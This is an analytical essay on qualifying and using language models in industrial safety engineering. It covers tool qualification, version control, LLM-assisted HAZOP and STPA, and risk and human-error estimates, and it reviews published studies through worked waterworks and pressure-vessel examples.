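*Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the British nuclear regulator, raises the risk grade for safety-critical functions from medium to high if failures are hard to detect, for example because they are "plausible but wrong". Adelard designed this grading for systems involved in running a plant. The report lists chat assistants that analyse or generate safety documents among the systems with minimal direct risk. That low rating assumes an effective check, since the report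 also warns that AI used in design could have a significant impact if nobody checks the output.

### Why ordinary qualification fits badly

A company that classifies its use of a model as TCL3 has four ways to qualify the tool under ISO 26262, according to El-Sayed: developing it to a safety standard, evaluating how the supplier developed it, validating it by tests, and relying on a history of successful use. Buyers of general-purpose models can rarely use the first two, because suppliers do not normally work to functional safety standards and disclose only part of how they develop their models. At its higher levels, the draft IEC 61508 scheme also recommends evidence such as module tests with measured coverage, but a neural network has no separate modules with defined functions to test.

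Validating a tool by testing requires a specification of correct output. A compiler has one because the programming language defines what each line means, but nobody has a complete list of hazards to compare a draft hazard worksheet against. TR 5469 lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying AI. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) also warns that under-specification limits what testing can achieve.

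Some properties of the output can still be specified. An ordinary program can check that every valve number in a worksheet appears in the equipment list, that every row cites a document, and that every pressure has a unit. These checks catch an invented valve reliably and with little effort, but they won't catch a missing hazard.

A second difficulty is that answers vary between runs. Say a model includes the closed outlet in nine drafts out of ten. A tester who runs the task once will probably see a good worksheet and pass the tool, but one in ten of the later worksheets will lack the hazard. Engineers can often reduce this variation by setting the software to always pick the most likely token. The repeated answer can still be wrong, though, and small changes of wording can still alter it substantially, which Otten and colleagues call "prompt brittleness". Two engineers who describe the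 same vessel in different words may get different hazards.

A history of successful use has limited value if the supplier keeps changing the model. El-Sayed gives the arithmetic for software in service. If failures occur at random with an average of *T* hours between them, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−t/T). To claim with 95% confidence that *T* is at least a million hours, a company needs about three million hours without a failure, because this chance must be no more than 0.05.

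By the same reasoning, a company that wants to show that a model gets fewer than one figure in 1,000 wrong needs about 3,000 independent answers, all checked and all correct. The questions must also be the kind that engineers will keep asking. A supplier may release a new model before the company has collected all the answers, and the count then starts again. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) raises the same problem for models that write safety-critical code, since each new version needs requalification.

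### Fixing the version, logging and retesting

These difficulties rule out ordinary qualification for most uses, but a company can still prevent the tool from changing unnoticed. The first step is to fix the version. The company needs either a dated version that the supplier promises to keep for a stated period or a model that it runs on its own computers. A product name such as "Copilot" is not enough, because the supplier can change the model behind it. Fixing the version matters because assuring a system that keeps learning in operation means showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

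The model's answer also depends on the standing instructions, the search program, the embedding model and the settings for choosing tokens, so a change to any of them creates a new version of the tool. The document store is an exception because it has to change whenever the plant does. Freezing it would preserve the old 10 bar drawing. The company should record which revision of each document the model used.

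A log of versions, prompts, retrieved passages and answers helps staff trace errors and find every analysis that used a faulty version. Keeping the engineers' corrections is also useful. If engineers accept 200 drafts in a row without changing a word, a supervisor should find out whether the model is excellent or the engineers have stopped reading the drafts.

Before changing any part of the set-up, the company reruns a fixed set of tasks for which domain experts have already agreed on the important content of the answers. The set should include traps from the company's own experience, such as a vessel whose drawing shows the wrong limit. Each task needs several runs because the answers vary. Engineers should look at the individual errors as well as the total score, since a new model may find more hazards overall and still miss one that the old model always found. Retesting shows whether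 the tool has become worse on known tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of how the tool will perform on an unfamiliar installation.

### One model, three uses

An engineer at the chemical works might use the same fixed model to search old records, to draft a HAZOP worksheet and to supply the probability that a relief valve fails. An error in any of these uses could leave the vessel without adequate protection, so the impact of each is TI2. The levels below are judgements by analogy with ISO 26262, and another assessor could reasonably grade some of the checks differently.

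| Use | Check before anyone relies on the output | Detection | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search assistant | Engineer opens the cited page | TD3 for a missed record | TCL3 |
| Search assistant | Engineer also goes through the register of all records for the vessel | TD1 | TCL1 |
| HAZOP draft | Team reads and corrects the rows | TD3 for a missing hazard | TCL3 |
| HAZOP draft | Team also compares the rows with past studies of similar vessels | TD2 | TCL2 |
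| HAZOP draft | Team completes its own study first and uses the draft only for additions | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Failure probability | Second engineer finds the number plausible | TD3 | TCL3 |
| Failure probability | Second engineer derives the number from test records | TD1 | TCL1 |

The model is the same in every row, and only the check changes. When the check is weak, the tool must meet a standard that a language model can hardly reach.

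An engineer who opens the old drawing cited by the search assistant cannot tell from it that the search missed the inspection report, so the assistant is less harmless than its citations make it look. The engineer can find the missing report by going through the register, as long as the register is complete. That takes longer than a search, but far less time than reading all the records.

The safest way to check the HAZOP draft is for the team to complete its own study first, but this also saves the least work. The team loses nothing if the model overlooks the closed outlet, and it may gain a hazard it had not considered. A team that starts from the draft saves hours but relies on the model for completeness. How well it notices omissions depends partly on how it organises the review. The workflow in SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* adds an earlier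 check, in which engineers review the model's description of the system before the model proposes any hazards. This check can catch a pump that the model left out, but the model may still miss some of the ways a correctly described pump can cause harm.

The failure probability is a single number and seems the easiest to check, but a plausible wrong number is hard to spot. The relief valve in the earlier example fails to open one time in 100. Suppose the model writes one in 1,000, which would also look reasonable to many engineers. With the outlet closing once in ten years, the calculated frequency of a burst before adding a trip is

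0.1 per year × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year.

The company tolerates 0.00001 per year, so a trip that fails one time in ten appears to be enough. With the valve's true failure rate, the frequency with that trip is

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 per year,

which is ten times the tolerable figure. A reviewer who only repeats the multiplication will confirm the wrong answer. Waiting for experience at the plant to correct it is no better. If staff test such valves 20 times a year in total, they will see one failure every five years on average, long after the company has installed the cheaper trip.

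A second engineer who finds two failures in 200 relevant tests gets one in 100 and catches the error at once. She must also make sure that the tests involved the same type of valve in similar service, since she can't learn much about a valve that solids can block from tests on one that handles clean gas. Then the company can use her number and no longer needs the model's. If there are no relevant records, nobody can make this check, so the use stays at TCL3 and the model's number must be left out of the calculation.

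## Using a model to identify hazards

Safety engineers must recognise that a vessel's outlet might be closed before they can ask how often its relief valve fails. To identify such hazards, they divide an installation into parts and ask the same questions about each one, which can take a team weeks of meetings. This repetition makes the questions easy to turn into prompts for a language model.

### HAZOP and STPA

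The guide-word method HAZOP has spread from the chemical industry to other kinds of installation, according to Elhosary and Moselhi (2024). A HAZOP team works from a piping and instrumentation diagram (P&ID), which shows the pipes, valves, pumps and instruments and how they connect. The team combines each guide word with a property of one section of the diagram. For example, "more" and "flow" give the deviation "more flow". Refining India (2025) describes using a model for the whole sequence, from choosing the parts to suggesting additional safeguards, for a plant that makes acrylic resin.

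System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a newer method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It starts from commands instead of pipes, so it can find accidents caused by bad interactions between components that each work as designed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarises its four steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each command in the diagram, they ask whether it could be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for ways each of these unsafe control actions could occur.

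A system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and, with four types of cause for each, 320 scenarios. Filling in a table of this size is tedious, so the task is well suited to a model.

A model also has to apply the method's definitions correctly. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system. *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides on MIT's website, reports that, for a satellite, ChatGPT could not produce any hazards that met this definition. When the user asked it to try again with the satellite as the system, it listed more component faults, such as a processing unit that fails to execute commands. An analysis that starts from component faults loses most of what distinguishes STPA from older methods.

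### Describing the installation

In a hypothetical waterworks, a pump doses chlorine solution from a storage tank into a water main. An analyser further along the main measures the chlorine in the water. A controller compares the reading with a target of 0.5 milligrams per litre and speeds up or slows down the pump. If the reading rises above 1 milligram per litre, an alarm sounds in the control room.

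An engineer can describe this line in words for a model to analyse. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, developed a template for such descriptions when they tested ChatGPT on a water heater. Their description names every element, states each connection in a short sentence ("The Thermometer measures the current water temperature"), gives the assumptions, and then defines the dangerous event. They ended it with "There are no more dangerous events" to keep the experiment limited to the event they had defined, because without that sentence ChatGPT brought up others, such as the water in the tank freezing. At a real waterworks, it would be a mistake to include that sentence before the team had finished its list of dangerous events, because the model might raise one the team had forgotten, such as a frozen dosing line.

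A written description can easily leave out a connection that its author takes for granted. Newer models also accept images, so the engineer can supply the drawing itself. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a picture of the control diagram, along with the losses and hazards already defined, so that it had information about the whole system when proposing unsafe control actions. However, the model still has to trace thin lines correctly across a crowded drawing.

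A third option is a machine-readable drawing, a file that records as data which instrument connects to which pipe. In *ChemE-as-Code*, Schweidtmann (2026) presents an open-source platform built on such files. In his demonstration, AI agents (language models that use tools and edit files) turned a written task into a preliminary design for an ammonia plant, including drawings and a HAZOP, for $224 in model fees. This shows that agents can produce a HAZOP from linked engineering files, but it provides little evidence of the HAZOP's quality because no independent engineer has reviewed the design. Schweidtmann writes that a HAZOP study still needs a team.

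Whatever the input, the engineer should review the description first, as in the staged workflow from SafeTRANS, which the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS developed. At the waterworks, the engineer can notice at this stage that the description lists an analyser and an alarm but not how they are connected.

### One prompt or many

The quickest way for an engineer to identify the hazards of a chlorine dosing line with a model is to ask for them in a single prompt. The answer will probably be a readable list, but the engineer can't tell which parts of the plant the model's analysis covered. With staged prompts, a program prompts the model with one guide word at a time and stores the answers in a table with a fixed format. A missing answer for a guide word such as "reverse flow" then appears as an empty cell.

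Diemert and Weber wrote their prompts from a template based on STPA's guide words. For the dosing line, one of these prompts would be "Could the Controller providing the speed-up command too long to the Pump result in the chlorine in the water exceeding 1 milligram per litre?" An analyst can quickly check the answer to such a narrow question. But a yes-or-no question may produce only one way for the event to happen, and hazard analysis needs all of them. Diemert and Weber suggest also testing open questions that ask for every way the command could cause the event.

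In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of working with ChatGPT on two systems that human experts had already analysed with STPA: automatic emergency braking in cars, and a system that reduces customers' electricity demand when the grid is short of power. In the first arrangement, the experts named the system and the method and accepted ChatGPT's answer. In the second, they prompted ChatGPT through the steps of STPA without questioning its answers. In the third, they analysed each answer and used their conclusions to write the next prompt.

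The single request produced some new unsafe control actions but missed some that the human experts had found. Both step-by-step arrangements found everything in the experts' analysis and more. The one in which experts examined every answer found the most, but it also took the most time and skill. Some of its advantage surely came from the additional expert work, since experts did not revisit the published analyses used as the baseline. Two independent expert teams validated the results, but both systems and their analyses had already been published, so ChatGPT's training data may have included parts of them.

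Dividing the analysis into stages only helps if the model uses its earlier answers in later stages. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a second systems-based method on their own. Neither model followed up on its previous outputs or reasoned about the system as a whole. A program or an engineer therefore has to include the agreed hazards in each new prompt.

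More elaborate prompting can also make results worse. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on hazard analyses from the car industry. They gave each model three worked examples and found that also asking it to write out its reasoning before the answer generally made its hazard descriptions slightly worse. Engineers who run a tool should test such additions on their own tasks rather than assume they help.

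The Fraunhofer workflow also uses retrieval to supply safety knowledge. A user's short request often looks very different from the text of a safety document, so the program first has a model write a hypothetical answer, then searches for passages that resemble it. The model lists candidate hazards under categories taken from standards, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant items before going on to the risk ratings.

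### "More flow" on the dosing line

Suppose the engineer gives the model a written description of the dosing line and asks about "more flow". The model fills in three rows, and the team reviews them alongside the drawing.

| Cause | Consequence | Safeguard proposed by the model | Team's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator leaves the pump on manual control at high speed | Too much chlorine in the supply | High-chlorine alarm | Accept |
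| Analyser reads low, so the controller speeds up the pump | Too much chlorine in the supply | High-chlorine alarm | Accept the cause, reject the safeguard |
| Valve after the pump fails closed | Too much chlorine in the supply | Monthly valve inspection | Delete, because a closed valve stops the flow |

The second row looks fine at first because the cause is realistic and the alarm exists. It would pass an automatic check that every instrument in the worksheet appears in the equipment list.

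An instrument engineer finds the mistake by tracing the alarm's and the controller's signals back through the drawing. Both come from the same analyser, tagged AT-1. The cause in this row is a fault in AT-1, so the alarm depends on the instrument that has failed.

Suppose deposits cover the sensor, and it reads 0.2 milligrams per litre regardless of how much chlorine is in the water. The controller speeds up the pump to correct the apparent shortage, until the true level reaches, say, 4 milligrams per litre. The alarm is set to sound at 1 milligram per litre, but it receives the same reading of 0.2 and stays silent. An operator who looks at the screen sees a low chlorine reading and may turn the pump up further by hand.

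In the first row, the same alarm works as a safeguard, because the analyser works normally when somebody leaves the pump running too fast. So the team has to judge each safeguard against a particular cause. A worksheet that lists all the causes of "more flow" in one cell and all the safeguards in another would hide the problem.

For the second row, the team could add a flow meter on the dosing line that stops the pump directly, without going through the controller, when the flow is too high. A second analyser would also help, but only if it has its own sample tap, because a clog in a shared tap could make both readings wrong.

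The model made this mistake partly because the written description mentioned an analyser and an alarm without saying that they were connected. An image of the drawing would have shown the connection. With a machine-readable drawing, an ordinary program could compare the instrument named in each cause with the sensor behind each safeguard and flag AT-1, but somebody would have to write that rule. When Schweidtmann planted faults in his ammonia design, the automatic checks found only the faults their rules covered. Similarly, a rule about shared sensors would not detect a shared sample tap.

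### How many of the suggestions are valid

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on HAZOP worksheets in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* They gave the same P&ID and prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini, and compared the worksheets with one that experts had prepared. Depending on the model, only 19 to 37 per cent of the generated scenarios were semantically valid, meaning roughly that they made sense as descriptions of what could happen in the plant.

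All four models nevertheless scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the expert worksheet. This is possible because text can resemble an expert's without being true of the plant. "The valve fails open" and "the valve fails closed" differ by one word, but in the dosing line a valve that fails open increases the flow and one that fails closed stops it. A supplier's claim of high similarity to expert worksheets is therefore very weak evidence that the scenarios are right.

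Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the study, only about 13 would be valid, and the team would have to delete or correct the other 21. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models or a staged workflow may well do better. The study still gives reason for caution about using a general model with one standard prompt and nobody to correct it.

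Lee and colleagues also found that the models mostly proposed procedural safeguards, which are things for people to do, such as inspections, training and written instructions. These are easy to suggest because they fit almost any plant, whereas to propose a flow trip for the dosing line, a model has to work out where the trip would measure flow and what it would stop. Procedural safeguards are also often weaker. Monthly calibration of AT-1 is sensible, but if the sensor fails the day after, the waterworks could overdose the water for weeks before anyone finds out.

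Diemert and Weber's older experiment suggests that errors become more common as the system becomes more complex. They asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of the water heater and, both being experienced in STPA, graded every word of the answers themselves. They found something correct and useful in 64 per cent of the answers and something wrong in 59 per cent. The share of incorrect words rose from 11 per cent for the simplest heater to 36 per cent for the most complex one, which was still much simpler than a waterworks. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that the valve letting water into the tank does not affect the temperature of the water flowing out, although incoming cold water cools the tank.

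Qi and colleagues found that complexity had no significant effect on the number or share of correct unsafe control actions. But their simplest group had only five commands, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Neither result is much evidence about current models. Plant operators should test whether quality falls when they move from analysing a single dosing line to analysing a whole treatment works.

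Wu and colleagues' test is the most informative about recent models, although it covers only cars and only one malfunction, unrequested drive force. Certified safety engineers had analysed 3,000 driving situations in industrial workshops, and the models had to describe the hazard in 1,000 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored close to 1 in most set-ups for identifying the people at risk, but no model scored above 0.2 for correctly describing the chain of events in its particular setting.

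In one example of a flawed answer, a model wrote that a car accelerates on a straight road and hits the vehicle ahead. In the engineers' version, the car is on a downhill road when it suddenly accelerates and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's accident is plausible, but it leaves out the slope and the distance, which affect whether the driver can stop in time. The inputs printed with the example include the distance but not the slope, so the model may never have been given the slope. Another language model graded the answers. Its scores generally rose and fell with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 answers, but it could still have been consistently stricter or more lenient than they were. The low scores are best taken as a sign of where recent models are weak rather than as an error rate.

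A hazard description for a waterworks can lose detail in the same way. "Too much chlorine reaches customers" applies to any dosing line, but the team also needs to know that the first customer is a dialysis clinic ten minutes downstream.

Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, a British conference, are closer to ordinary engineering practice. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, tried to produce a credible HAZOP of a portable system for making drinking water. They combined worked examples with prompts that split the reasoning into steps, and experts on the system reviewed the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compared model-written hazard analyses and safety goals with those of experienced engineers. She sees the models as useful for documentation, traceability and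 passing on knowledge, but not as substitutes for expertise. Fulford and colleagues also see the model as support for the early stages of the work and advise caution.

Good prompts reduce the number of invalid suggestions but don't eliminate them. The Chemical Engineer's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes a week-long effort to tune HAZOP.AI, an application that worked in separate steps with an independent check on the results. The answers improved dramatically over the week, but the model still sometimes produced failures that were not credible or conclusions that the available information did not support.

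The time an organisation saves depends mostly on how long people need to read the output. Liang and Sin report a workflow that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*. If a team of five spends two minutes on each row, the review takes nearly seven hours, or more than 33 person-hours. A full study may still take longer. But if most rows are invalid, the team spends most of that time on impossible deviations and may have little patience left for the credible ones.

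### Hazards that are not on the list

The team lost a couple of minutes to the closed valve in the third row of the worksheet. An invalid row does serious damage only if the team accepts it, as it might have done with the alarm. Because the row is in the worksheet, a competent person at least has the chance to object.

The dosing line has another cause of "more flow" that the model did not list. The storage tank stands on a platform, well above the point where the solution enters the main. If the pressure in the main falls during a repair, chlorine solution can siphon out of the tank and through the stopped pump. The new flow trip does not prevent this because the pump is already off. When the supply returns, the first customers receive a slug of heavily chlorinated water.

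Even a careful check of the worksheet's rows won't reveal that the siphon is missing, because every row can be correct without it. The grid of guide words doesn't reveal the gap either, since the cell for "more flow" is already filled in. A P&ID normally doesn't show heights to scale, so even a model that read the drawing perfectly might not have been able to infer the siphon. An operator who climbs the platform to check the tank knows how high it stands. If somebody asks her what happens when the main loses pressure, she may well think of the siphon, and the team can then add a valve to prevent it.

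Most published measures of quality do not count the hazards that a model misses. The 19 to 37 per cent in Lee and colleagues' study is a share of the scenarios that the models wrote, so a model that listed only three obvious hazards would score 100 per cent. Raeisdanaei and colleagues likewise asked how many of GPT-4o's suggestions an engineer would accept as valid. Their test case came from the official STPA handbook, which the model may have seen in training, so its suggestions may be better than they would be for an unpublished plant.

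The few comparisons that look for omissions suggest that a model alone leaves gaps. ChatGPT missed some of the experts' items when Qi and colleagues gave it a single request. SafeTRANS reports that the Fraunhofer workflow produced better hazards than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but its results were less complete than those of experts working without it. This finding comes from one limited manufacturing case, but it is important because the workflow already had the reviewed description, staged prompts and retrieval that its developers recommend. Expert teams overlook hazards too, and estimating how many are missing from a new analysis requires a separate method.

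Trying to remove invalid items can lead a model to omit more valid ones. Using 38 commands from the electricity system, Qi and colleagues compared a general template, which gave ChatGPT a role and a task, with an STPA prompt, which spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action. The share of correct items was about 6 percentage points higher with the STPA prompt, but ChatGPT found an average of 1.5 fewer correct items per command. The researchers suspect that the narrow STPA prompt made ChatGPT's answers more conservative.

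For hazard identification, the general template was probably the better choice, even though its output looked worse. An expert can delete a wrong item in a minute or two, but an omitted one may go unnoticed until there is an accident. This reasoning holds only if the list is short enough for people to read properly. The difference in the number of items was also only just statistically significant. An engineer could also run both prompts and merge the lists, though the result would contain some duplicates.

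### Before or after the team's own session

Starting from the model's worksheet saves a team hours, but it can narrow the team's thinking. People who have just discussed three causes of "more flow" may find it harder to think of a fourth, particularly if the meeting is running late.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, turns this concern into a formula. He supposes that people working alone find 85 per cent of the hazards and that the model finds 65 per cent. The people who then review the model's list can add some of the remaining 35 per cent. If *a* is the fraction of their usual ability to find hazards that they keep after reading the list, one reviewer and the model together find

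0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × *a*.

With *a* = 1, the result is about 95 per cent, well above what the person would have found alone. Siddique assumes that reading the list narrows people's thinking, that they spend most of their effort checking the items on it, and that managers shorten the schedule because the draft arrived quickly. He multiplies these effects and gets an *a* of about 0.1. The result is then 68 per cent, so the person would have done better without the model.

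If the person works first and the model then looks for gaps, the 85 per cent of hazards that the person finds stay on the list, and the model can find some of the other 15 per cent. Siddique assumes that the person's list steers the model away from some of these remaining hazards, and that the person rejects some of the model's good suggestions, so together they identify about 90 per cent.

He chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The formula also assumes that people are as good at finding the hazards the model misses as at finding any others. That is doubtful for a hazard like the siphon, which depends on a fact that is not in the documents. With his figures for people and the model, reading the draft first does harm only if *a* falls below about 0.67, meaning people lose more than a third of their ability to find what is missing. This could plausibly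 happen to a tired team with a polished worksheet, but it is far from certain.

The team and the model can also list hazards separately, and a lead analyst then merges the lists. Neither influences the other, but the analyst has to sort out duplicates. A more cautious option is to limit the model to clerical tasks, such as formatting the worksheet and checking references to standards, and leave hazard identification to people. The team then saves less time and misses any hazard that only the model would have suggested.

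Siddique recommends choosing an arrangement for each activity instead of one for the whole project. For the pipes that carry rinse water to the drain, the waterworks could start from a model's draft. For the chlorine system, where a missed hazard could poison people, the team could hold its own session first and then ask the model, preferably in two separate requests. One would include the team's list and ask for gaps, and the other would leave the list out so that it could not influence the answer.

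The finished worksheets may look identical whichever way the team worked. An independent assessor can tell how the team worked only if it recorded who or what proposed each row, and whether the people had seen the model's list before making their own suggestions. An extra column in the worksheet is enough for this if somebody fills it in during the session.

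## Using a model to estimate risk and human error

Once the waterworks team knows that chlorine solution can siphon out of the tank, it has to decide how much protection the hazard justifies. That depends on how badly people could be hurt and how often the pressure in the main falls. The team records these estimates as ratings, such as "serious" and "seldom", or as numbers, such as once in ten years.

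A language model can produce a hazard description or a risk rating within seconds, but the rating gives a reviewer much less to check. "Severity 4" looks the same whether or not the model took account of a dialysis clinic downstream. The company pays for protection it doesn't need if the rating is too high, and may install an automatic shutdown that isn't reliable enough if it is too low. Later steps in the analysis use the rating without the reasoning behind it, so a mistake is then harder to notice.

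### How one number changes the answer

Engineers have calculated accident frequencies for large installations since the 1970s. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. The analyst calculates the frequency of an outcome by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch leading to that outcome.

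Take the pressure vessel at the chemical works, whose outlet closes by mistake once in ten years. Suppose the company has no automatic trip and relies on an operator to hear a high-pressure alarm and stop the pump. Human reliability analysis, the estimation of how likely people are to fail at a safety-relevant task, gives the operator an error probability of 0.001. The relief valve fails one time in 100. The vessel bursts only if both fail, so the expected frequency is

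0.1 per year × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year,

or once in a million years. This is ten times better than the company's tolerable figure of 0.00001 per year. But if the operator really fails one time in 100, the frequency is

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year,

which is ten times worse and leaves no margin at all.

Both calculations treat the two failures as independent, which is wrong if the alarm's sensor and the relief valve share a pipe connection that solids can block. Suppose one in ten of the valve's failures happens this way. The alarm then stays silent, and even a very good operator does nothing. If the valve has failed, the probability that the operator also fails to act is

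0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101,

and the frequency of a burst becomes

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.101 ≈ 0.0001 per year.

That is about 100 times the first result and ten times the tolerable figure. Raising the operator's error probability from 0.001 to 0.01 now increases the frequency by only about 8 per cent. An analyst could spend weeks refining that probability with a model's help and still get the frequency wrong because nobody had asked about the pipe.

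### Probabilities of human error

The operator's error probability is the hardest of the three numbers to justify. Staff can test a relief valve, but they can rarely observe people in a real emergency, and operators in a drill may be unusually alert. Analysts therefore use structured methods. In IDHEAS-ECA, the NRC's recent method, they describe the scenario and its tasks, then define the human failure events, which are the failures that affect the course of the accident. For each event, they consider whether people could fail in detection, understanding, decision-making, action or coordination between teams. They then assess the conditions that make failure more likely and calculate a probability.

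Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could apply the IDHEAS-ECA method to a nuclear plant. They first asked the model to act as a senior reactor operator and write two scenarios of a steam generator tube rupture, in which water from the reactor circuit leaks through a broken tube into the steam system. One scenario was simple, and the other added equipment failures and a reduced crew. The model then analysed both scenarios with IDHEAS-ECA, and two experts in the method reviewed the analysis. The model received no plant data or procedures, so everything it wrote about the plant came from its training.

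The scenarios were technically coherent, with realistic alarms and valve indications, although two of the pressure settings may have come from different plant designs. The analysis was much weaker. The model started with the failure events and left out the narrative, timeline and task analysis that should have come first. The reviewers considered its six events too narrow. For example, it separated cooling the reactor from lowering its pressure. Analysts commonly treat these as one event because the crew alternates between them and each affects the other.

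The model also mixed in ideas from other methods. It assessed "teamwork" where IDHEAS-ECA has "interteam coordination", which a tube rupture typically doesn't require. The reviewers had to point out that conditions in IDHEAS-ECA either have no effect or make failure more likely, so they never have a "positive" effect.

These mistakes can change the result, even if they look like mistakes of terminology. An analyst who allows positive effects may lower an error probability in a way the method does not permit. Splitting one event into two can cause a larger error. If the analyst gives each part an error probability of 0.01 and multiplies them as if they were independent chances to recover, the result is 0.0001. A crew that has misunderstood the leak will probably get both parts wrong, so the true figure could be close to 0.01.

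Hildebrandt and Arigi did not have the model calculate any probabilities, so their test can't show how large its numerical errors would be. The test also covers just one model and one type of accident. A newer model with the method's manual in its document store might well use the right terms and follow the steps in order. It would still need the plant's own procedures and someone who knows how crews use them.

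A more cautious method is to take the error probability from a table. In *KRAIL*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a description of a task and propose its attributes, such as how familiar the situation is and which mental function could fail. An expert accepts or corrects the proposal, and a program then looks up a base error probability in IDHEAS-DATA, the NRC's collection of human error data. The model cannot invent a probability, but if the expert accepts a wrong attribute from it, the program can still look up the wrong probability.

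Choosing the wrong row of the table can make the estimated error probability far too high or too low. One pair of rows gives the probability that people dismiss critical data while assessing an emergency. It is 0.0016 if they have not already formed a mistaken expectation and 0.25 if they have, more than 150 times higher. A written procedure is unlikely to show which row applies, but an instructor who has watched crews in the simulator may know that they tend to blame a faulty sensor first.

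With five worked examples in the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the factor influencing performance in 72 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the category. The model was counted as correct if the right factor was among its top five suggestions, so the expert still had to choose between them. The test had only 96 cases, which the researchers prepared partly with a language model. Several entries in IDHEAS-DATA, including the pair above, are expert judgements, so looking up a number there makes it traceable, which is useful, but not certain.

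In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate entire control-room crews in the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They hoped to measure failures of teamwork that methods based on individual tasks leave out, such as junior staff keeping quiet about their doubts. The simulated crew at Three Mile Island took 134.8 minutes to correct its diagnosis, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident.

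This match is weak evidence because a moderator program gave the models hidden instructions whenever they departed from plausible history, for example by recovering too early. Even with this steering, the pass rates for face validity (roughly, whether the behaviour looked realistic) were only 43.5 and 52.6 per cent. An analyst simulating how a crew would handle a future accident has no historical record to steer the models towards.

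### Required performance levels for machines

Two tests on machinery provide clearer evidence about ratings because they had reference answers. Process plants use similar rules to decide how reliable a trip must be, so the tests are relevant even though a weaving machine isn't critical infrastructure.

Under ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, an engineer grades a hazard by the severity of the injury it could cause, people's exposure to it and their chance of avoiding it. The engineer then uses a chart called a risk graph to find the required performance level, which is how reliable the protection must be, on a scale from a (lowest) to e (highest).

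| Injury | Exposure | Level if avoidance is possible | Level if avoidance is scarcely possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slight | Seldom or short | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious | Seldom or short | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | d | e |

Iyenghar (2025), in *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, used the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-4-Turbo, to analyse four machines under ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machine risks. Experts reviewed its answers and prompted it again until they matched the levels in a published German report, so the final agreement was necessarily complete. At a new installation, experts would have no published answers to compare with the model's. The prompts also named the main hazards, so the test provides little evidence of how well ChatGPT would find them unaided. Iyenghar estimates that the arrangement cut analysis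 time by roughly 30 to 60 per cent.

ChatGPT's intermediate answers are more informative. After its first assessment, the experts asked it to reassess each machine with protective measures in place, such as better obstacle detection on a driverless transport vehicle. ChatGPT then lowered a level from d to c on three of the four machines. The change was right for a motorised gate, but it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one for collisions between the transport vehicle and workers, and for the function that limits a printing press's speed while its guard door is open.

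Iyenghar attributes the vehicle error to underestimating how severe collisions would be and how often people are in the way. The question may also have contributed by listing protections, which suggested a lower level. Lowering the level because of those protections is circular, since the required level specifies how reliable the obstacle detection has to be. An analyst who assumes the detection already works will conclude that a less reliable detector is good enough.

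A larger test on the same risk graph has since covered six models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 mini and the small reasoning model o3-mini. It used 100 hazards in the standard's wording and another 100 that a safety engineer described in everyday language. On the standard wording, the models averaged at least 99 per cent correct when the prompt included the rules of the graph. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but left out the rules, accuracy ranged from 40 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 to 99 per cent for GPT-5 mini. On the engineer's wording, several models got only 55 to 60 per cent right when the prompt included neither the rules nor instructions on how to reason.

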